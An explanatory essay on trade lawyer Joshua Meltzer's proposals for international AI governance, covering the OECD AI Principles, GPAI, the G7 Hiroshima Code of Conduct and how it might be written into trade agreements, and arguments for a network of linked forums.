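# Joshua Meltzer on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and OECD-based AI cooperation

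## G7 and OECD work on AI before the Hiroshima process, 2016 to 2022

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's programme on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) and other advanced AI. Japan launched it in May 2023 while president of the G7, a forum of seven large advanced democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) in which the EU also takes part. Five months later the G7 issued a voluntary Code of Conduct for AI developers. Much of the groundwork came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares policies and agrees non-binding standards. Joshua P. Meltzer, a trade lawyer, has written about how both bodies might help keep the AI rules of like-minded governments compatible. He and several co-authors were working on that problem before the Hiroshima process began.

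Meltzer came to AI through trade. He worked as a trade lawyer and negotiator in Australia's foreign ministry, then as a diplomat in Washington. He later joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where, according to the World Bank's *Joshua Meltzer*, he studied the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and of free trade agreements. He also teaches digital trade law and, according to Melbourne Law School's *Dr Joshua Meltzer*, was an expert witness in *Schrems II*, the litigation in which the EU's top court struck down a major arrangement for sending personal data to the US. People with this background tend to ask how much a national AI rule costs foreign firms and whether an international standard could achieve the same result for less money.

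He appears to have left Brookings during 2026, although the Melbourne page still lists it as his employer. He was an editor of Brookings' *USMCA Forward 2026* (2026), a March report on the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, but by July Brookings' *Experts* did not list him. According to Brookings' *Christopher Sands*, another scholar now leads Meltzer's former initiative on that agreement.

Meltzer's AI work there centred on the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, have run since 2020. He led it with Cameron Kerry, a Brookings fellow. The FCAI is a "track 1.5" dialogue, in which officials can talk with outside experts without committing their governments. The officials come from the US, the EU, Canada, the UK, Japan, Singapore and Australia, so the whole G7 is represented (France, Germany and Italy through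 the EU), along with two close partners. The forum holds discussions and publishes reports but makes no decisions.

### From Takamatsu to the OECD AI Principles

Neither the G7 nor the OECD makes binding AI law. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its leaders and ministers meet and agree on texts, and the presidency moves to another country each January. The OECD has a treaty and a large secretariat in Paris, and its members can adopt Decisions that bind them, but for AI they chose a non-binding Recommendation. A government that ignores a Recommendation may face awkward questions from its peers, but it faces no penalty. Such texts have an effect when, for example, a parliament copies a definition into statute or a company writes a principle into its engineering rules.

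Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary not written by Meltzer, argues that small groups of similar governments can move quickly and avoid gridlock and watered-down texts. A wider set of countries can then build on what they agree. The early history of AI governance fits this argument fairly well.

In 2016, the G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan, under a Japanese presidency and proposed international governance of AI for the first time. The work then passed to the OECD, which had the staff and committees to do it. The OECD's timeline starts with a foresight forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. From 2018 to February 2019, an expert group worked out what a set of principles should cover, and in May 2019 the member countries adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, the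 leaders of the G20, a larger group of major economies, endorsed their own AI principles, which drew on the OECD's. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members, so the OECD's ideas had spread beyond its membership of mostly wealthy democracies.

The Principles have two parts. Five of them concern anyone who develops or operates AI:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
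- Developers and operators should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, fairness and non-discrimination.
- They should be transparent, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can understand and challenge its results.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working life.
- The organisations and individuals involved should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their role.

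The other part recommends that governments invest in AI research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, create a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate across borders, including on technical standards.

It is hard to object to any of this, which helps explain the quick agreement. The text contains no thresholds or tests, so two governments could follow it in good faith and still pass laws that no single product could satisfy at the same time. The OECD spent the next three years on more practical material. In 2020 it opened the AI Policy Observatory, an online collection of data and national policies, and set up a network of experts. It released a framework for classifying AI systems in February 2022 and created its first official working party on AI governance a month later.

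### The Global Partnership on AI

While the OECD worked on principles, Canada and France wanted an institution. Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019 (Brookings's 2024 commentary dates each a year too early). Canada proposed an International Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body through which scientists assess climate research for governments. The proposal also suited domestic politics in both countries. Montreal, in electorally important Quebec, has a large community of AI researchers, and President Emmanuel Macron was trying to make France an AI power.

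At the 2019 summit in Biarritz, every G7 member except the US supported the panel. Canada and France had seen it as a check on the American preference for leaving AI to the market. The US joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The panel then became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. The US also supported placing the partnership at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as its foundation.

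GPAI began work in June 2020. OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists its fifteen founding members as the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia. By then it was quite different from an IPCC for AI. The OECD hosted the secretariat, but expert groups did the substantive work on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. A centre in Montreal and another in Paris supervised these groups.

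According to Brookings, this design caused trouble almost at once. Other members felt that Canada and France controlled the work, and the OECD had no clear way to contribute to it. Governments also found it nearly impossible to pay money into another government's centre. To attract members, GPAI's founders had let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, so the budget was uncertain and staff kept leaving.

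The disagreement over purpose probably did more damage. Many of the experts believed they had signed up to recommend policy. The US and some large European governments held that only officials with a formal mandate, meeting in places like the OECD and the European Commission, should set norms, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying them out. This left the experts frustrated and led to few useful outputs, while the OECD's own expert network produced a definition of AI and a classification scheme that governments could use. The commentary defends GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, so it may dwell on the failings of the earlier arrangement. Still, the confusion over purpose was there from the start. France said in 2019 that GPAI would have a long-term role in proposing guidelines for AI. GPAI was more successful at recruiting members and had 29 by the time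 of the merger.

### The 2021 report of the Forum for Cooperation on AI

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the first attempt at a comprehensive AI law. Six months later Kerry, Meltzer, Andrea Renda, Alex Engler and Rosanna Fanni published the FCAI's progress report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, with Brookings. It drew on the forum's roundtables and their own research. At least 60 countries had adopted some form of AI policy since Canada's first national strategy in 2017. Several were moving from principles to rules. Canada, for example, had a directive on AI in government, and Singapore had a model AI governance framework.

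The five co-authors give largely economic reasons for countries to cooperate on AI rather than each regulate for itself. AI needs data, computing power and skilled people, all of which are used more efficiently at scale, so governments that each build their own capacity duplicate one another's spending. Different rules also add costs for companies, because a firm that sells in several markets may have to build a separate version of its model for each, or collect and store its data in different ways. Small firms find this hardest to afford. The co-authors give the example of a product that combines a language model from Canada, a video analysis algorithm from Japan and network analysis from France. Such a specialised supply chain depends on open markets, and policies that governments adopt in the name of "digital sovereignty", such as requirements to keep data inside the country, can break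 it up.

Some of their reasons are political. They argue that no country can apply AI to climate change or pandemics on its own, and that democracies need to defend openness and human rights against the uses of AI by "techno-authoritarian regimes", naming China as one.

The economic argument, which applies the ordinary case against trade barriers to a new product, is plausible, but it was a forecast. The executive summary gives no estimate of what divergent AI rules would cost, and in 2021 there were few such rules whose effects anyone could have measured. The two lines of reasoning also conflict somewhat, because scale favors including as many countries as possible, even China, while shared values favor a smaller group. The co-authors try to accommodate both. They want Chinese engineers and officials in international standards bodies, provided that industry leads the work, and they want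 FCAI governments to agree in advance on consequences for any country that uses those bodies to stall.

Because countries have different legal traditions and economies, the co-authors do not ask for identical laws and expect countries to keep competing within a set of common principles. They hope early cooperation can achieve more than regulatory cooperation usually does, because AI policy was young everywhere and there were fewer settled national habits to undo.

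The fifteen recommendations in Brookings's 2021 report begin with a commitment to consider international cooperation when drafting national policy. A common definition of AI comes soon after, because the definition determines which products a law covers. If one country counted ordinary statistical software as AI and its neighbour did not, they would disagree about what to regulate before discussing any risks. The report calls for a broad definition that does not depend on any one technique, and treats the work of the OECD's expert group as a starting point. The co-authors thought there was little time to act because the "rather broad" definition in the EU's draft was already going through the legislature.

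The co-authors thought governments could soon agree on the general idea of a risk-based approach, which the US and the EU had both endorsed. Under this approach, the heaviest duties fall on the uses of AI that could do the most harm. The details would take longer, since governments still had to settle how to classify uses, how to weigh benefits against risks and who should assess them. The co-authors also proposed "redlines", a short list of uses that all FCAI governments would prohibit. Their example of a first entry was social scoring by governments, in which the state rates its citizens. The list could grow as governments agreed on more uses to prohibit.

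Other proposals were more modest and perhaps easier to carry out. One was a shared platform for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. If countries designed their sandboxes similarly, a developer might test a product in one country and use the results in the others. Common criteria for auditing AI systems would work similarly and could create an international market for auditors.

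The report's five co-authors devote four of their recommendations to technical standards, the topic in it closest to Meltzer's own field. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. But the agreement covers only goods, and much AI is provided as a service, so a government could disregard an international AI standard for services without breaching it. The co-authors recommend new trade rules to close this gap, first in agreements between two or a few countries and eventually in the WTO. They also warn against writing standards before a technology is mature enough for anyone to know what a good standard would contain.

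Under the proposal for joint research, governments would choose a large problem that crosses borders and pool resources on it, with CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station as models. The results would be a public good, open to poorer countries too. Working on a concrete project would also force the partners to settle questions about data, risk and ethics that they could otherwise go on discussing in the abstract. In a further FCAI paper, listed among Meltzer's publications in APO's *Joshua Meltzer*, the priorities are climate monitoring and privacy-enhancing technologies. According to the 2021 report, geopolitical rivalry and protectionism would make collaboration on this scale harder than it had been for the earlier projects.

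The OECD and GPAI have only supporting roles here. In the executive summary, the OECD is a source of definitions and policy data. GPAI hosts projects that explore regulatory questions, and its data governance working group is one of several channels, alongside talks in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group and between the EU and the US. The co-authors write that the G7 agreed in 2018 to establish GPAI, but they do not mention the American refusal of 2019 or discuss the problems with GPAI's design. They address their recommendations mostly to the FCAI governments and give neither body a task of its own. They expected individual countries to begin by declaring that they would cooperate, which might in time lead to a joint declaration with clear commitments.

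## The Hiroshima code and Meltzer's plan to put it in trade agreements, 2023

The G7 produced a joint text of this kind two years later, after ChatGPT had made generative AI urgent for governments. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI process, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. According to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), the suggested topics included governance, intellectual property, transparency and disinformation, and the group was to work with the OECD and GPAI. The leaders had asked only for talks, and the proposal for a code of conduct came from another forum eleven days later.

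### How the Code came about

The US and the EU discuss technology policy in the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which met in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May. In the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), the two sides added generative AI to an existing roadmap on AI risk and described this work as complementing the G7's. According to the law firm Covington's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023), Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice president for digital policy, also announced that the US and the EU would write a voluntary code covering topics such as risk audits and transparency, and propose it jointly to the G7 leaders.

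She was in a hurry because the EU AI Act was still in the legislature and few people expected it to come into force before 2026. In Reuters' *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023), she hoped that industry could commit to a final text "very, very soon". In Science Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT*, Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, similarly said that there is almost always a gap between the arrival of a technology and the laws that deal with it, and that voluntary codes open to like-minded countries could help in the meantime.

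Most of the wording came from Washington. On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), US officials had consulted 20 other governments, including those of all the other G7 countries, and wanted the commitments to support Japan's process. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

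That month the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) promised a code for developers and published ten draft principles. They had prepared by using the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report on a questionnaire about the members' priorities. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct. They called on developers to commit to the Code in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023).

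The European Commission first announced at Luleå that it intended to work on a code, according to its *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). Meltzer's *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (2023) treats the July commitments as the Code's basis, as does *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* by Inflection AI, one of the seven companies that made them. The texts support this view, since each of the eight commitments has a counterpart in the Code and the headings on public reporting are almost identical. The EU can fairly claim much of the credit for the idea of a code, and the US for most of its content.

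### The eleven actions

The Guiding Principles and the Code share eleven headings. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* explains each one briefly and applies, where relevant, to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The Code is for developers and goes into more detail.

Both texts build on the OECD AI Principles of 2019, mainly by being more specific. The OECD had asked for systems that are robust, secure and safe. Under the Guiding Principles, developers should have independent outsiders test their systems, look for misuse after release, and protect the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it). For transparency, which the OECD had called for in general terms, developers should publish a report on each significant release and, where feasible, mark AI-generated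 content with a watermark or something similar. For accountability, they should also publish a policy on managing risk.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* gives the most space to testing. Under the code, developers should test a system at several points in its life, above all before release. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Developers should check whether the system could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it could control physical systems, copy itself or train other models. They should also consider bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. After release, developers should keep watching for incidents, and the G7 encourages them to offer prizes to outsiders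 who report flaws.

Several actions concern information. Developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do, disclose their risk management policies, and tell other companies, governments and researchers about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The remaining actions are more varied:

- protect models against hackers and disloyal staff
- help users recognise AI-generated content
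- invest in safety research
- give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change and health
- contribute to international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them
- manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property

The last of these was not among the ministers' ten draft principles in September, although they had said they were still considering copyright and data protection. Risk management policies and technical standards have separate headings in the Code but not in the July commitments. The Code also covers existing systems, whereas the promises about particular models in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

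None of this is binding, and each jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" recur throughout, and no threshold of computing power or capability defines an "advanced" system. The G7 did promise to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, GPAI and others, which led to the OECD's reporting framework in 2025. Habuka and Socol de la Osa write in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the digital ministers endorsed a broader policy framework that includes the Code on 1 December 2023.

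### Why Meltzer favoured the G7

Meltzer's paper came out in November 2023, within about a month of the Code. It covers foundational AI models, his term for large general-purpose models, such as large language models, on which other applications are built. Meltzer expects governments to regulate AI mainly at home and in different ways. His case for international cooperation builds on the FCAI's 2021 report. For foundational models, he wants governments to update shared principles, spread the lessons of early regulation, and widen access to data and computing power. He thinks existing forums and trade agreements could do much of what advocates of a new international organisation want, so he does not propose one.

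According to the paper's acknowledgement, IBM and google.org fund the Brookings programme that published it, and Meta, PwC, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs donate to Brookings. Google and Meta had made the July commitments. The paper's headline forecasts also come from donors, including Goldman Sachs's estimate that language models could raise global GDP by 7 percent. Some of the recommendations, such as free data flows and fewer barriers to cloud services, would suit large technology firms, though binding disclosure would give them new duties. Brookings states that the conclusions are the author's alone.

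Meltzer calls the G7 "the most likely place for effective discussions on AI". The group had worked on AI since 2016, and its members have much of the world's computing power, AI talent and technology companies, so their rules matter most. He accepts that seven countries do not represent the world, but the host invites other countries each year, and the European Commission and the OECD attend, which gives the results wider support.

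Meltzer thinks the TTC could work faster and in more detail because it has only two parties and concentrates on technology. By May 2023 it had agreed a list of 65 AI terms, the sort of groundwork that standards and audits need. But work that only two parties have agreed has less influence elsewhere, and he suggests starting similar work on standards in the G7. He also thinks the TTC's government-to-government format will limit its relevance.

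Meltzer expects little progress in the G20, because of tensions with China and Russia, or in the WTO, which already struggles with new trade issues and would be slowed further by rivalry over AI. He still considers WTO rules on technical standards important, despite the gap for services that the 2021 report noted. His choice of forums leaves China out of nearly everything he recommends. He calls China's involvement clearly important but beyond the scope of the paper. This is a large omission in a plan for international cooperation, though an understandable one in a paper about trade policy.

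Meltzer names the OECD as one of the three leading forums but discusses it mostly as a source of texts that others could adopt, such as its 2022 declaration on government access to personal data. He leaves aside GPAI and two Indo-Pacific groupings because they had "yet to lead on AI governance" in the way the G7, the TTC and the OECD had. He does not mention the disputes over GPAI's purpose, though its thin record fits his judgment. The G7 leaders had nonetheless just named GPAI as a partner in the Hiroshima process.

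Meltzer's plan also leaves out some risks. He writes that the G7 and the TTC "may not be well suited" to the problem of aligning AI's goals with those of humans, particularly when AI becomes superhuman, or to national security uses and related cybersecurity problems. The only reason he gives is that other forums are discussing these issues. One was probably the AI Safety Summit that the UK held on 1 and 2 November. These risks are hard to keep separate, however, because the Code itself covers self-replication, weapons and cyberattacks. A trade agreement that cited the whole Code would therefore cover them too.

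### From forum to trade agreement

Trade agreements take years to negotiate but, unlike G7 texts, they are binding. Meltzer proposes that governments first share experience and test new forms of cooperation in the G7, the TTC and the OECD, then write what proves useful into a free trade agreement or a digital economy agreement. The latter is a trade agreement devoted to matters such as data flows and standards. This would also help with a weakness he sees in the existing arrangements, which is that progress made in one forum often does not spread beyond it.

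There was some precedent for including a voluntary scheme in a trade agreement. In the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), the three governments recognise a privacy scheme from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group as a valid way to transfer personal data. A few agreements also mentioned AI. New Zealand and the UK had gone furthest, with a commitment to take a risk-based approach to AI rules.

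The Code is one of several texts Meltzer would put in trade agreements. He suggests that the agreements refer to the AI risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and that governments promise to base AI rules on a risk assessment, as WTO members already must for food safety. He also wants countries to recognise one another's auditors, so that a company does not have to pay for the same audit twice. His opening table lists the Code among the remedies for four of six kinds of risk: discrimination and toxic content, security and privacy, misinformation, and weak accountability.

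Meltzer briefly makes four proposals for the Code. Trade agreements would refer to it as a set of steps for all developers of foundational models. They could also turn its provisions on information sharing and disclosure into binding commitments. Governments would need to agree on what information companies should report and in what form. Governments could also spread the Code by including it in their procurement contracts.

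### One promise, from company to treaty

In July 2023, some companies promised the White House that they would publish a safety report on each major new model. The report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. In October, before Meltzer's paper came out, the G7 put much the same duty into the Code's third action, adding risks to human rights and a request to keep reports up to date.

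Meltzer proposes that two governments, say Japan and the UK, next refer to the Code in a trade agreement. They would make its disclosure provisions binding and agree on the contents and format of the reports so that people in each country can compare them.

Meltzer does not draft a clause, so this example is inferred from his proposals. A clause in an agreement between Japan and the UK might require each government to ensure that developers in its territory publish a report, in an agreed form, on every significant release. Each country would have to pass a law or regulation, decide which systems and releases it covers, choose a regulator and set penalties. If Japan failed to do this, the UK could complain to Japan and perhaps use the agreement's dispute procedure, but developers would answer only to the domestic rules.

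Meltzer describes the Code as steps that developers "would agree to take", but it is governments that sign trade agreements, and he does not explain how they would pass the duty on to companies. Several agreements, including the CPTPP, a large trade pact centred on the Pacific, already contain a commitment to protect personal data, which members carry out through their own privacy laws. An AI clause could work the same way. However, a government that had failed to get a disclosure law through its legislature would have to try again while a trading partner waited for it to comply.

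The Code's loose wording would also cause problems in a binding clause. While the text is voluntary, a company can decide for itself what counts as "meaningful information" or a "significant" release, but a regulator or dispute panel would have to decide if it were binding. Because the G7 expects to revise the Code, negotiators would also have to decide whether the clause covers later versions.

Procurement avoids much of this because the government is the buyer. The government can promise a trading partner that it will buy only from developers that publish the reports, then put that condition in its contracts. Meltzer gives the idea one sentence, but it may be the easiest of his proposals to carry out. The condition would not apply to developers that sell nothing to governments.

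### Source code, European standards and weak clauses

Trade agreements can also make oversight of AI harder. The USMCA, the CPTPP and the Australia-Singapore digital economy agreement all prevent a government from demanding a company's source code as a condition of entering its market. Meltzer considers this protection useful because control of the code can mean control of the model. He argues that regulators can still get access when they need it. Under the USMCA, a regulator or court can require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against leaks.

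This answers the simplest form of the objection. The exception less clearly covers routine checks by private auditors, and Meltzer says that audits of the model and its data may be necessary. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, note that current digital trade chapters do not address model weights, safety documentation or whether outsiders can audit a system. The Code's public reports should be less of a problem, since a company can publish its test results without publishing its code.

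European law is a harder problem for Meltzer's proposal that governments base their AI rules on international standards, including for services. The EU AI Act requires standards to address risks to fundamental rights. The existing international standard on AI risk helps an organisation manage risk by its own criteria, and European standards bodies may find this inadequate and write their own standards. WTO rules on goods already let governments depart from an unsuitable international standard, and Meltzer would keep some flexibility of this kind.

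As a remedy, Meltzer proposes an open drafting process in which anyone can comment and regulators must give reasons. This would help to expose protectionism presented as concern for rights. It would not resolve a sincere disagreement, so a company would still face two standards. The same disagreement could also arise over a common reporting form if the EU wanted more on fundamental rights than its partners would accept.

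Governments have so far made little use of the second tier. Kushe and Mugdha found in December 2025 that only 18 trade agreements provided for AI to any extent, and they cite a WTO count in which 2 percent of agreements had an explicit AI provision. Two years after Meltzer proposed binding disclosure, most of the clauses still repeated the soft language of the forums, committing governments only to "endeavour" to cooperate or exchange information. The first article devoted to AI, in the Australia-Singapore agreement of 2020, was of this type, and most later ones have followed it.

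Kushe and Mugdha still prefer trade agreements to the alternatives, because WTO talks on digital trade have stalled and they think a global AI treaty is unlikely. They would add deadlines for making best-effort clauses binding, and a standing committee that could update an agreement's technical annexes. If the G7 revised the Code, such a committee could also decide what to do about a clause that cites it.

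## The case for many linked forums, 2024 to February 2025

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and three of OpenAI's founders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, called for an international AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Guterres also set up an expert advisory body on AI, which published an interim report in December 2023. Meltzer did not propose a new international organisation for AI that year. Over the next fourteen months he answered such proposals in three texts, two of them with co-authors. All three favour distributed governance, in which many linked forums share the work and none is in charge.

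### A reply to the UN's advisers

The advisers had been more cautious than Guterres. According to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), they mainly proposed seven functions, such as scanning for new risks and helping countries share data, computing capacity and talent. They left open whether one institution or a network should perform these functions.

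In *Should the UN govern global AI?* (2024), Kerry, Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff argue for a network of linked forums. Renda co-wrote the FCAI's 2021 report, and Wyckoff used to run the OECD's science and technology directorate. The four want governance to be "iterative" as well as distributed, so that rules change as people learn. They argue that governments still had much to learn about the risks and would need help from the companies that build and apply the models, and that no existing initiative could do all this alone. They add that setting up a body like the IAEA took decades and several treaties.

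That last point is only partly right, since the IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Its inspection system took much longer, and most countries accepted full inspections only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Someone who expects AI to need inspections one day could take this as a reason to start early.

The four authors would rather extend what already exists. An American pilot scheme that gives researchers outside the big technology companies access to data and computing power could grow into an international one. The new AI safety institutes in the US and the UK, which test advanced models, could work with a similar EU centre on consistent guidance about risk. The authors see an "essential role" for the UN because it can convene more countries than the G7, the OECD or GPAI, and can help poorer ones obtain AI and develop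 their own. But they say it should not displace other efforts, and they do not want a single governing body, even as a goal, for the foreseeable future.

### A few countries for risk, many for access

Meltzer developed the argument that spring in a sole-authored essay, *Developing global AI governance for foundational AI*, for the Hinrich Foundation, a trade charity. His reasons for international cooperation are largely the same as in his 2023 paper. The most relevant here is access, because many countries cannot afford computing power, software tools and good data on their own.

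He then argues that a fairly small group can deal with the risks of foundational models, because only a few governments and large companies have the money to build them and the information needed to judge them. To find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a government needs specialists and authority over the developer. Expanding access needs a much broader membership. A government that wants to provide universities in East Africa with computing power needs partners there, money and probably a cloud company. Meltzer calls this "variable geometry", meaning that the membership changes with the task.

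This is a sensible way to choose who attends a meeting, but countries other than the few that build the models would also suffer if something went wrong. The small group would also have to include China, which had companies building such models but is not in the G7.

Meltzer left China outside the scope of his 2023 paper. In the Hinrich Foundation essay, he writes that rivalry between the West and China will limit what the G20 and the UN can achieve, but that governments clearly should look for ways to cooperate. He would start with individual issues on which interests should align, such as the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the kind of narrow agreement Meltzer had in mind, but the two governments reached it outside all his preferred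 forums. Meltzer was also encouraged by China's attendance at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. China signed the declaration there but not the one at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

Meltzer argues that the IAEA is a poor model because AI is a general-purpose technology with both civilian and military uses, private companies lead its development, and its capabilities change faster than multilateral bodies usually move. Other researchers were reaching similar conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported in March that the search for a single institution had faded within a year, and that many people now expected several overlapping ones.

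These reasons count most against an agency responsible for AI in general. A narrower agency could inspect only the largest models, and its job would be easier because, as Meltzer observes, few organisations can afford to build them. A later discussion paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, warns that current international efforts do not seem on track to detect or prevent the development of unacceptably dangerous systems, and proposes a treaty. Meltzer does not say which of his forums would detect or prevent the development of such systems.

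### GPAI joins the OECD

While Meltzer was defending a variety of forums, two of them, GPAI and the OECD, merged their AI work. The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. According to GPAI (2024), its members could not agree on a new one, so they extended the old one by six months and set up a working group. The group proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or combining GPAI with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. The members chose the second option in March 2024, partly to save money and avoid duplication, and announced it in New Delhi in July.

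The OECD (2024) put the combined membership at 44 countries on six continents (Meltzer and his co-authors give seven in their 2025 paper). Six members are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All members have equal standing in a plenary that meets at least twice a year, approves publications and admits new members. Experts may propose projects and join the discussion but have no part in decisions, so governments have won GPAI's old dispute over who makes policy. The plenary works by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision.

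Wyckoff, writing alone for Brookings that September, drew lessons from GPAI for the UN. He advised the UN to convene the many groups already working on AI, including those outside the UN system, and to adapt a body with a good record before building a new one. He said a new body should have at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, and a precise mandate with milestones. He also thought broad membership could come later, since GPAI had nearly doubled in size in four years.

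He expected the merger to give GPAI a steadier budget, from members' dues and voluntary contributions, and a direct route into the OECD's non-binding standards. The OECD produced more useful work than GPAI before the merger, which supports his advice to use a body with a track record. However, a former OECD official might be expected to like the merger.

### The G7 as an incubator

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) made the fullest version of the argument in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published on 10 February 2025 as governments met in Paris for another AI summit. They describe the G7 as an "incubator", where a small group of like-minded countries agrees on something that larger bodies then develop and pass on. The OECD AI Principles had spread in this way. After the G7 adopted the Code of Conduct in 2023, Japan recruited other governments to support it through the Friends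 Group, while the OECD worked on a way for companies to report what they were doing.

The four authors think the G7 is a logical place to start for several reasons. Its members are motivated and fairly like-minded, so they can agree quickly. They have access to the experts and research needed for complicated questions about AI. They also have jurisdiction over the main developers, and a more immediate duty to protect their own populations, because AI is being built and used fastest in their countries. Bureaucracy and geopolitical tension might slow a larger or more centralised structure.

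The Code's history supports the point about speed, since the G7 had a final text within five months. The word "incubator" fits less well, because the idea for the Code came from the TTC and most of its content from the White House, and the AI Principles were likewise the OECD's work. The G7 has been better at starting work and giving it political backing than at developing ideas itself.

The point about jurisdiction depends heavily on the US. Kerry and colleagues cite estimates that put total AI investment at $763 billion in the US, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. Other G7 countries can regulate what American companies sell in their markets, but only the US government has direct authority over most of the leading developers. If it lost interest, the G7 could still publish principles, but they would have much less effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had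 also just released a model that appeared to compete with leading American ones on some tests. Kerry and colleagues accept that AI governance will change if such successes continue.

### Who the Friends are

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Friends Group at the OECD on 2 May 2024. It is a voluntary framework for countries that support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima process. The 2025 paper gives its size as 49 governments "beyond the G7" in one place and 56 in another. Neither figure is right. The founding list, in *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD)* (2024) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 49 names, but these include the seven G7 countries and the EU. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined later in 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The group therefore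 had 55 members when the paper came out, or 47 without the G7 countries and the EU.

The group had grown to 58 members by October 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), and to 66 by March 2026, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026).

These totals make the G7's reach look wider than it was, because most members of the Friends Group already belonged to the EU or the OECD. Of the 41 other founding members, 24 belong to the EU, which already takes part in the G7, and ten more belong to the OECD. Only seven were in neither: Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. There was no African member until Kenya joined twelve days later. By February 2025 the number in neither body had risen to twelve, so the group had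 begun to spread the G7's work to new countries.

### The comparison with the internet

Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, a network of networks in which data can take many routes, so a failure at one point rarely stops the data from getting through. They expect many forums to give AI governance the same resilience. They also cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its connection points. More linked forums should therefore spread information about AI, including its risks, more quickly.

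The comparison with the internet does not show that more forums govern better. The internet's many routes let data get around obstacles, and a message arrives unchanged because all the networks use the same basic protocols. AI forums produce different texts, so a government or company that dislikes a safety rule in one text can look for a weaker rule in another.

Metcalfe's law is based on the number of possible pairs in a network, which for *n* forums is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Five forums have 10 pairs and twenty have 190. Each pair is a possible channel for information, but somebody also has to keep the two forums' texts consistent.

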